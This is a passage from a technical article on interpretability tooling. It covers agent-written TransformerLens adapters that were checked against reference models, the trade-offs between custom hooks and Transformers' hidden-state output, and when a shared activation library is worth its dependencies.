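Those adapters are the best available evidence of how well agents do this work. Many matched the original model's output exactly. The contributors also found that TransformerLens had been ignoring a setting for how some models encode positions, which had made its reconstructed attention wrong. However, the automated checks missed some faults, including crashes in compatibility mode. The work went well largely because the contributors could compare every adapter with a reference model and investigate any mismatch.

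Without such a comparison, agent-written code is harder to trust. IRTK, an interpretability library with over 170 analysis modules, carries the warning that it was "initially vibe-coded by Opus, so YMMV" (your mileage may vary). There seems to be no study comparing error rates in shared libraries with those in hooks that people or agents write for one project.

For a single model in plain Transformers, a short hook is usually the better choice, provided that the researcher checks its output against the list of hidden states that Transformers can return. If the texts are short, that list may be all the project needs, and passing `output_hidden_states=True` returns it without a hook. Long texts take a lot of memory this way because Transformers keeps the hidden states for every layer and token. One text of 10,000 tokens in an 8-billion-parameter Llama takes 2.7 GB.

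A shared library is worth its dependencies once a project covers several architectures, reads values inside attention, or captures activations inside a serving engine. Coding agents struggle with that last task, and a mistake in it can mix up requests without any error message.
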